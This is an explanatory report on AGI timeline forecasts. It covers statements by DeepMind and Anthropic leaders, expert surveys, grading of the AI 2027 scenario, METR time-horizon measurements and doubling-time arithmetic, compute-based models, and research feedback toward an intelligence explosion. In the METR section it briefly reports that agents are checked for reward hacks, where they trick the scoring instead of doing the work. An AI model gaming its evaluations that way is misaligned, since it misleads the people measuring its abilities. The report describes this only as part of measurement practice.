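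Hassabis's definition of AGI may also have changed. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him at the Davos meeting in January 2026 as saying that AGI would need every human cognitive ability, including the kind that produced general relativity and Picasso's paintings. Hassabis then added "physical intelligence", such as an athlete's control of the body, and said that robotics was still far from it. The Free Press Journal (2026), reporting his October forecast, describes the target as the full range of human cognitive abilities and doesn't mention physical ones. It also describes his "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity for itself. If his definition no longer includes robotics, the target is easier, and some of the six-year change in his forecast doesn't reflect progress. The Free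 Press Journal also notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has hardly changed his forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023) dates it to a 2011 blog post. He repeated it in 2023 and 2024, and in September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He also said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived.

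The date now applies to what Legg calls "minimal" AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he puts full AGI, which could also produce work such as new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years later, or 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Legg's full AGI is close to what Hassabis described at Davos, so the two DeepMind co-founders currently differ by several years on roughly the same milestone.

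| Forecaster | Stated | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | January 2025 | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years | 2027–2028 |
| Andrej Karpathy, co-founder of OpenAI | October 2025 | AGI in about a decade | About 2035 |
| Demis Hassabis | December 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| Demis Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI in about 2030 | 2029–2031 |
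| Gary Marcus | Mid-2026 | No AGI this decade | 2030 or later |
| Shane Legg | September 2026 | 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 | Median 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The critics' dates are closer than their tone suggests. Marcus thinks that AI is "not even close" to AGI as Hassabis defined it at Davos, but he forecasts only that AGI won't arrive before 2030. Karpathy's decade, counted from his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, ends in the mid-2030s. The AI researcher Yann LeCun objects to the method more than to any particular year, because he does not believe that large language models can lead to human-level intelligence.

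### Incentives and selection

Heads of AI companies have a commercial interest in promising fast progress, but they may have other motives too. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. A forecast intended to prompt preparation might sound more certain than the forecaster feels. At Davos, though, Hassabis also objected to AGI becoming a "marketing term", and he gave a later date than most of his rivals.

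The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to slow AI development, and early dates support that goal. But Kokotajlo and Lifland published later dates throughout 2025, even though this exposed them to ridicule in the press. Critics also have reputations to protect. Marcus has argued for years that the industry oversells its systems, so conceding that AGI will arrive early would hurt him more than it would hurt a forecaster with no public position.

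Selection bias is probably harder to correct for than dishonesty. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company or take up AI forecasting, so those who know most about the subject tend to be people who already expected it early. In 2021, Lifland kept his median forecast at 2060 partly because he thought the field attracted people with short timelines. This correction made his forecast worse, and by the following summer he admitted he had underestimated progress.

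He also attributes his shift from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly to spending time around people with earlier dates. Kokotajlo gave his "end of 2029" in August 2025 after a conversation with another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt. Listening to well-informed colleagues is sensible, but when forecasters influence each other, five who agree may hold only two or three independent opinions.

Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat this agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal than any one method gives. The methods are only partly independent, because the people who use them read the same papers and try the same new AI models. Prediction markets also attract few traders on questions that may take decades to settle, so someone with a stake in an AI company could push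 the price towards a convenient date at modest cost.

### Predictions from before the 2020s

Researchers have made confident forecasts of human-level AI since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but by 1985 they could do very little of it.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in past predictions of AI. According to a RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, they found that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year. This "moving horizon" is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to matter but far enough away that nobody will soon hold them to it. The set of predictions was small, so the pattern is only suggestive. The review's summary also calls for some caution, because language models drafted most of the review.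 Its researchers checked every reference after finding that the drafts sometimes cited papers that did not exist.

The pattern can be compared with the surveys already described:

| Forecast | Asked in | 50% year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2024 | 2042 | 18 |
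| LEAP experts, AGI before 2100 assumed | 2026 | 2050 | 24 |

The three most recent survey dates all fall in the 15-to-25-year band. They could still be right, but if people give roughly the same answer in every decade, hearing it again tells us little about this decade. Answers outside the band, such as the 45 years researchers gave in 2016 and the two to three years Hassabis gave, are more informative because they don't reflect a habit of placing AGI about twenty years away. In the AI Impacts series, the wait fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024, far more than the eight years that passed. It would have stayed constant if respondents had kept moving the date back as time passed.

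Legg's forecast is an even clearer exception. In 2011 he gave 2028 as his date for AGI, which was 17 years away and well inside the band, but he has not moved the date since. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reports that the prevailing view once put AGI 50 to 100 years away, if it came at all. Whether or not AGI arrives in 2028, Legg predicted the direction of expert opinion better than most experts did.

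The best-known recent miss came in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do the job better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton based advice about a whole profession on a forecast about reading images. Software can now find many abnormalities on scans, but radiologists also consult with other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses, so a medical student could not have chosen a career on the basis of a correct forecast about image reading alone.

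### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a better test of forecasting accuracy than most predictions because it made dozens of specific claims about the months after its publication. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical forecasts for 2025 with what happened. For each forecast, they calculated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 50% means half as fast as predicted. They estimated the overall pace at about 65%.

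That figure depends on how one combines the scores. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped the predictions into categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They were scoring their own work and, to their credit, prefer the lower figures.

In one of the component scores, the time horizon at 80% success was growing at 104% of the pace implied by the project's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the project's published graph, which contained an error. Either number is defensible, depending on whether the forecast is graded on the model or on the graph readers saw.

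A pace can be converted into a date by stretching the scenario's calendar. From publication in April 2025 to the full automation of coding at the start of 2027 is 21 months, and the scenario reaches superintelligence 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace:

Coding automated: 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, or December 2027

Superintelligence: 33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months, or mid-2029

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

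By July 2026 their preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%. Progress probably sped up, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 from the comparison. One of those had been a clear overestimate, so dropping it would raise the average even if progress had not sped up.

At 75%, the same calculation gives 28 months and puts automated coding in August 2027, only four months earlier than at 65%. Both dates depend on a larger assumption, that the later part of the scenario will run at the same relative pace as the beginning. The scenario mostly describes steady improvement in 2025 and early 2026, but has AI taking over AI research in 2027. A good score on the early part is therefore only weak evidence that the 2027 part will prove accurate.

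### Errors about capability and errors about use

Simon was far too optimistic about what machines would be able to do. Recent forecasters have more often expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that its median expert had underestimated recent progress on benchmarks, which agrees with Todd's comparison. Lifland also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in 2022.

Progress has fallen short of some forecasts, however. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, but the actual best was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also cite a separate survey in which forecasters expected 88% by the end of 2025, against an actual 81%. The typical expert has underestimated the speed of progress, but people who already expected very fast progress have sometimes overestimated it.

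Forecasts of what people will do with AI have more often predicted change too early, as Hinton's did. *AI 2027* predicted much more public attention to AI by 2026 than one survey has found, and this was the scenario's largest numerical error. It also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which as far as the forecasters know has not happened. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the equivalent company in the scenario.

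Revenue, however, grew faster than forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, and forecasters in the same survey that overestimated SWE-bench underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. But a firm can buy thousands of AI subscriptions before it changes how anyone works. The scenario was also right that the AI assistants of mid-2025 would struggle to find wide use, even as specialised coding tools took off.

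Legg drew the same distinction in 2024. ITPro Today reports that he expected AGI soon but thought its practical deployment was "decades away", because the cost had to fall and robotics had to mature first. Few other forecasters who expect AGI before 2030 have publicly predicted such a long gap between its arrival and its deployment.

### What short-range accuracy can show about long-range dates

Nobody has a track record on AGI itself, since no forecast of it has yet resolved under a demanding definition. It is tempting to trust whoever did best on last year's benchmarks instead. That helps with one part of the problem. A forecast date depends on how fast AI is improving and on how much improvement AGI requires:

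Time remaining = doublings still needed × time per doubling

Two forecasters can agree that some measure of ability doubles every four months and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. If one thinks AGI needs six more doublings and the other thinks it needs 30, the first will expect it in two years and the second in ten. Both will predict three doublings in the coming year, and if three occur, both will have been right, though their dates will still be eight years apart. Short-range accuracy therefore tests the estimated doubling time but not the number of doublings needed, which remains a matter of judgement. In April 2026 Kokotajlo revised both estimates. He took the faster doubling time from measurements, but he cut the required time horizon from three years to one because a new model impressed him.

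Even a question that does resolve may separate forecasters less than one would hope. In LEAP's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%. Imagine a reader who trusts one expert from each group equally. If AI solves such a problem in time, the reader's trust in the optimist should rise from 50% to

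0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.30) = 73%

This is a real gain, but it would take several such results to settle which of them to believe about AGI.

Some evidence also suggests that forecasting skill transfers poorly between kinds of question. Sarma and colleagues point to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed widely about the risks of AI after months of structured argument. At least one group must have been badly wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. They did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

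Consistent errors in one direction are still informative. An expert who has repeatedly underestimated benchmark progress has probably underestimated how fast AI is improving, and should move their AGI date earlier unless AGI also requires more progress than they thought. The earliest dates will be the easiest to check. Amodei's window closes in January 2028 and Hassabis' latest one in October 2029. Legg's forecast will be hard to score even then, because a 50% chance by 2028 can be the right estimate whether or not AGI arrives.

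## How is a date calculated from measured trends?

Most forecasters who count doublings use METR's time horizon. They calculate a date from today's horizon, a doubling time and a target, which is a matter of judgement. Based on METR's figures from May 2026, AI could complete a working year of software work by 2028 if growth continues at its recent pace. The date moves into the 2030s if growth slows or if the work has to be highly reliable.

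### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

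An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks the runs for "reward hacks", in which the agent tricks the scoring instead of doing the work, and fits a logistic curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that the curve relates success to the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. It can be written as

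P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

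### The series and its doubling times

| Model | Added to METR's page | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 16 hours or more |

The table mixes two versions of the test. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. By May the larger set was also too easy, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

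METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure has passed through two news outlets, so it is less certain than those in the table.

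There are several estimates of how fast the horizon doubles:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original paper, 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt, for 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt, for January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Lifland, April 2026 | 4.5 months | 6.3 times |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 4 months | 8 times |
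| The November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which also found that growth may have sped up since 2024. The paper's main result was seven months, though press reports sometimes give it as four. The second and third figures come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

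The estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. A long period includes the slower growth of the early 2020s, while a short one depends on a few uncertain measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the two horizons in the table imply a doubling time of two months. But Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Across that range, the doubling time between the two models could be anything from three weeks to more than two years.

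Even so, recent measurements have been high more often than low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours at the median, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. If the report of a working week is right, the horizon reached the top of her range more than a month before the end of the year, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

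### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its length at time t is

T(t) = T₀ × 2^((t − t₀) ÷ d)

where T₀ is the horizon at the starting date t₀ and d is the doubling time. Rearranged to give the wait until a target T, this becomes

t − t₀ = d × log₂(T ÷ T₀)

Suppose the target is a task that would take a person one working year, or 2,000 hours. From 16 hours in May 2026, the 50% horizon must grow 125-fold, which takes about 7 doublings. At four months each, the doublings take 28 months, so the date is September 2028.

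The same model's 80% horizon, 3.1 hours according to the Forecasting Research Institute, is about 9.3 doublings short of a working year.

| Doubling time | One working year at 50% success | One working year at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | September 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 7 months | Mid-2030 | Late 2031 |
| 12 months | Spring 2033 | Late 2035 |

Nobody has measured a doubling time of 12 months, so the bottom row represents a marked slowdown. A return to the average pace of 2019 to early 2025, shown in the middle row, is enough to move both dates into the 2030s.

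The stricter success rate adds 2.3 doublings, which delays the date by nine months if the horizon doubles every four months, or by more than two years if it doubles once a year. Even 80% is a low standard for much paid work, since few firms would keep an accountant who got one set of books in five wrong. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, but the fitted curve gives a rough estimate. Horizons of 16 and 3.1 hours imply a b of about 0.84, which puts the 99% horizon at about four minutes. Reaching 2,000 hours from there takes almost 15 doublings, which would last until spring 2031 at four months each, or the start of 2035 at seven. The curve may well be wrong that far from the data, but METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend.

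The November reading gives a slightly earlier date. If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the doubling time is 3.6 months, AI will be able to complete a working year of software work in the summer of 2028. Kinniment and colleagues' update therefore makes little difference to a forecast that already assumed a doubling time of four months, but it matters more to one that expected growth to return to the older pace.

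### Problems with the measurements

METR has few very long tasks, and Cotra notes that many of the human completion times for them are guesses. To time a month-long task, METR would have to pay several skilled people for a month each, and some of them would fail. As models improve, the measurements that matter most for forecasting therefore depend on the least certain data. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks, but METR estimated the human times for those too.

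Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the years when the best models were progressing through this easier range will look too fast. The best models were well beyond that range by April 2025, when o3 reached 110 minutes, so this effect does not explain the rapid growth since then.

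A more basic problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says engineers and businesspeople constantly repost the chart, often to suggest AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR explicitly rejects that reading. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that software can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. The human times also come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for an experienced employee, who would finish sooner.

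METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen, although much of the data was weaker. METR found similar exponential growth but very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some office task were a hundredth of the one for software, it would need 6.6 doublings to reach software's current level. That would take just over two years at four months per doubling and almost four years at seven. Under a definition that covers every occupation, AGI would arrive only once AI had reached the required horizon in the last of them.

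### Measurements from real work

Some AI companies now publish results from their own research, which lets researchers compare the benchmark with ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts.

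If the starting point is 16 minutes in October 2026, a working year is 12.9 doublings away. The date is then early 2031 with a doubling time of four months, spring 2034 with seven months, and August 2039 with 12 months. Measuring real work instead of a benchmark can therefore delay the forecast date by more than a year and a half, even at the same growth rate.

OpenAI's figures suggest faster growth than Naam's do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents did on tasks half as long, so the horizon at those success rates more than doubled in seven months.

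The two findings can both be true, because they concern different success rates. An agent may fail at a ten-minute job because a researcher worded the request badly or a tool broke. Such failures keep the 80% horizon short however capable the agent is, but they have less effect on tasks where it fails most of the time anyway. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for these failures and says the remaining uncertainty does not change his conclusions much. Researchers also probably give harder work to better agents, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam's figures are good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do in practice, but weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving.

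Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Companies can train a model intensively on problems with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, but it is harder to train one to choose a research direction because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. If AGI depends mainly on that kind of judgement, a trend in checkable software tasks could be the wrong one to extrapolate.

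### What horizon would AGI need, and will the trend hold?

Forecasters do not agree on which time horizon to use as the target. A working year is convenient because few assignments are longer, but a system that could write software for a year might still be unable to run a law firm or teach a class. Lifland and colleagues are unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough even to automate all coding at an AI company. A tenfold change in the target adds or removes 3.3 doublings, or 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months. The faster the horizon grows, the less the choice of target changes the forecast date.

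One argument is that the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential. An AI that could outperform people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, so at some point each doubling would have to take less time than the one before. This makes some sense for people, since somebody who can manage a two-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a four-year one. But the argument assumes that the horizon measures skill at every length, and the tasks METR can build may cover only a small part of that range.

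Small changes in speed add up. Starting from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, suppose the first doubling takes four months:

- If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in mid-2028.
- If every doubling takes four months, it does so in mid-2029.
- If each takes 10% more time than the one before, it does so in early 2031.

After only one or two doublings, the noise in METR's readings would make these paths almost impossible to tell apart.

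METR's original paper found that a steady exponential fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that shoots up to infinity. It also rejected an S-shaped curve, because growth had not begun to slow. But the first half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so the good fit doesn't rule out a plateau. Growth could slow if companies cannot keep adding chips, energy and researchers at the same rate, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research.

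### Forecasts from computing power

Before forecasters could extrapolate time horizons, they estimated how much computing power AGI would need. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg all started from the number of operations the human brain performs each second, then estimated when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec forecast AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg settled on the late 2020s.

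In 2020 Cotra published a more detailed version known as the biological anchors report. Instead of asking how much computing power it takes to run a brain, she asked how much it would take to train something like one. She also allowed for better software by using "effective compute":

effective compute = computing power used in training × software efficiency

If a new training method achieves the same result with half the computing, software efficiency doubles, and so does effective compute. In this kind of forecast, AGI arrives when a developer's available effective compute reaches the estimated requirement. Cotra's forecast had a median date of 2050.

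Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, that training compute grows fourfold a year, and that software efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year and reaches the target in 2.8 years. If the requirement is 1,000 times larger than that, the wait only doubles, to 5.6 years, because growth is exponential. But the brain is the only working example of general intelligence, and nobody knows whether an artificial system needs a similar amount of training, so an estimate of the requirement could easily be wrong by a factor of a million.

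Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model used the same kind of requirement but also let AI contribute to the research. He divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to 100%. At each step in the model, the share of automated tasks and the available computing power determine how much research gets done. The research improves software efficiency, although each improvement takes more effort than the last. Greater efficiency raises effective compute, which allows AI to automate more tasks at the next step.

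The model originally gave 2040 for AGI with Davidson's settings. Computing power and software have since improved faster than he expected, and the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. GATE, a later model of the same type from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings.

The AI Futures Project says this approach has a surprisingly good record compared with other forecasts of the time. That is generous to Moravec, whose first date passed without AGI, and Kurzweil's and Legg's dates are still in the future. But the forecasters were right that computing power is a main cause of progress, and their models gave dates in the first half of this century when many researchers expected a much longer wait.

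### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model still uses effective compute but no longer bases the requirement on the brain. Its first stage ends with the Automated Coder. To estimate the effective compute this milestone needs, the forecasters originally extended METR's trend to the time horizon they thought it would require. Because the horizon depends on effective compute rather than the date, slower growth in computing power means slower progress in the model.

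In the second stage, which ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, AI develops "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from them. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is and how quickly that taste improves. The third stage ends with Top-Expert-Dominating AI and superintelligence. In some simulated runs it takes months, while in others progress slows until more computing power becomes available. The model mainly describes AI research, and the forecasters admit that its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough. Its AGI dates are therefore less reliable than its coding dates.

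Of the three methods that Lifland and colleagues used in August 2026 to set the Automated Coder's requirement, their favourite is coding uplift, the number of times faster that programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20:

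5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21 months, or May 2028

The present uplift is less certain than this suggests. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April survey, but they may well have overestimated the benefit of their own company's product. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay the same, an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

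Kokotajlo's doubling time is also a compromise. The Anthropic surveys implied about two months, or three and a half months after correcting for one unusually strong model. He chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

The third method extrapolates company revenue. In a simpler version from December 2025, the AI Futures Project started from leading AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion a year and projected it growing 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters acknowledged that there was "something silly" about this, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. Revenue is easy to measure, but no particular amount of it corresponds to AGI.

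### Which inputs are measured?

| Input | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Today's time horizon | Measured, but unreliable above 16 hours on the tasks METR used until May 2026 |
| Past doubling time | Measured, although the forecaster chooses the period |
| Horizon an Automated Coder needs | Judged |
| Present coding uplift | Partly measured, through one study and staff surveys |
| Uplift of an Automated Coder | Judged, with help from the model |
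| AI's research taste and how fast it improves | Mostly judged |
| Future growth in computing power | Projected from past growth and expected limits |
| Weight given to each of the three methods | Judged |

Because the inputs are uncertain, the forecasters give each one a range of possible values. A computer then draws one value from every range, calculates a date and repeats this many times. The median of those dates is the model's forecast. Their spread shows how uncertain the date is if the ranges and equations are right, but it doesn't account for causes of delay that the model omits.

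Lifland therefore adjusts the result by hand. In December 2025 the model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had similarly moved the previous model's date from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had when the new version moved the project's date for fully automated coding three to five years later. The forecasters attributed more of the shift in their views to better modelling, especially of how AI speeds up research, than to new evidence about AI.

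New evidence had a larger effect in November 2026. After METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated runs that matched the part of the speed-up they attributed to AI. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027, but few of the original runs matched, so that date depends on a small and unusual subset. Requiring the runs to also match a smaller speed-up in May gave later dates, and most of the simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

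## Could AI that does AI research bring the date forward?

Trend extrapolations usually assume that AI keeps improving at a steady rate. But AI companies increasingly use AI to develop its successors, so better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. This process, known as research feedback, is the main reason to think a forecast in the 2030s may be too late. AI already seems to have sped up progress at Anthropic, perhaps nearly doubling its pace. Nobody knows yet whether that speed-up will produce further ones.

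### How research feedback works

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems that can do research add to a company's research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which expand it again. If this loop were strong enough to compress years of progress into months or less, it would produce an "intelligence explosion". The group includes senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

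They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while new chips and data centers take years. Once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading company's existing computers could also do the work of at least several million of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, however, because discoveries get harder as people use up the easy ones. Forecasters summarise the balance between added research and harder discoveries as r, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Software quality here means how much useful AI work a company can get from a given amount of computing power.

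Suppose that AI does all the research, computing power is fixed, and the amount of research done each month is proportional to software quality. To double quality, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the workforce doing it is twice as productive:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for this one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

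When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and when r is below 1, each takes more. If the first doubling takes four months, the difference soon becomes large:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings, about a 1,000-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | Almost 18 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 years 1 month |
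| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 1 year 2 months |

If r stays fixed above 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time. That can't happen, so r must fall at some point, and nobody knows how much software could improve before it does.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster than it is now within about a year and a half.

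Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty substantial. One difficulty is that AI companies bought more computing power while hiring more researchers, so the historical data don't clearly show what the researchers would have achieved without it. If the extra computing power produced some of the progress, the true r is lower than the estimate of 1.2, which would not have to drop much for the feedback to fade.

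These estimates also assume that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, they limit the pace. Suppose AI does half the work of a project ten times as fast as people would, and people do the other half at their old speed:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) = 1.8

Even an infinitely fast AI doing half the work would raise the overall speed-up only to 2. If the AI kept its original speed but did three-quarters of the work, the speed-up would be 3.1. At this stage, the share of the work that AI can do matters more than how fast it works.

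### How much of the research AI does now

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, collect the figures that companies have published about their own use of AI. Chan and colleagues supply the earlier figure for code:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that AI wrote | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 90%, November 2026 |
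| Share of Anthropic's AI research work that its model Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| AI agents at work at Anthropic at one time | – | About 30,000, August 2026 |
| OpenAI's agent workdays per human workday in research | – | 5.7, November 2026 |

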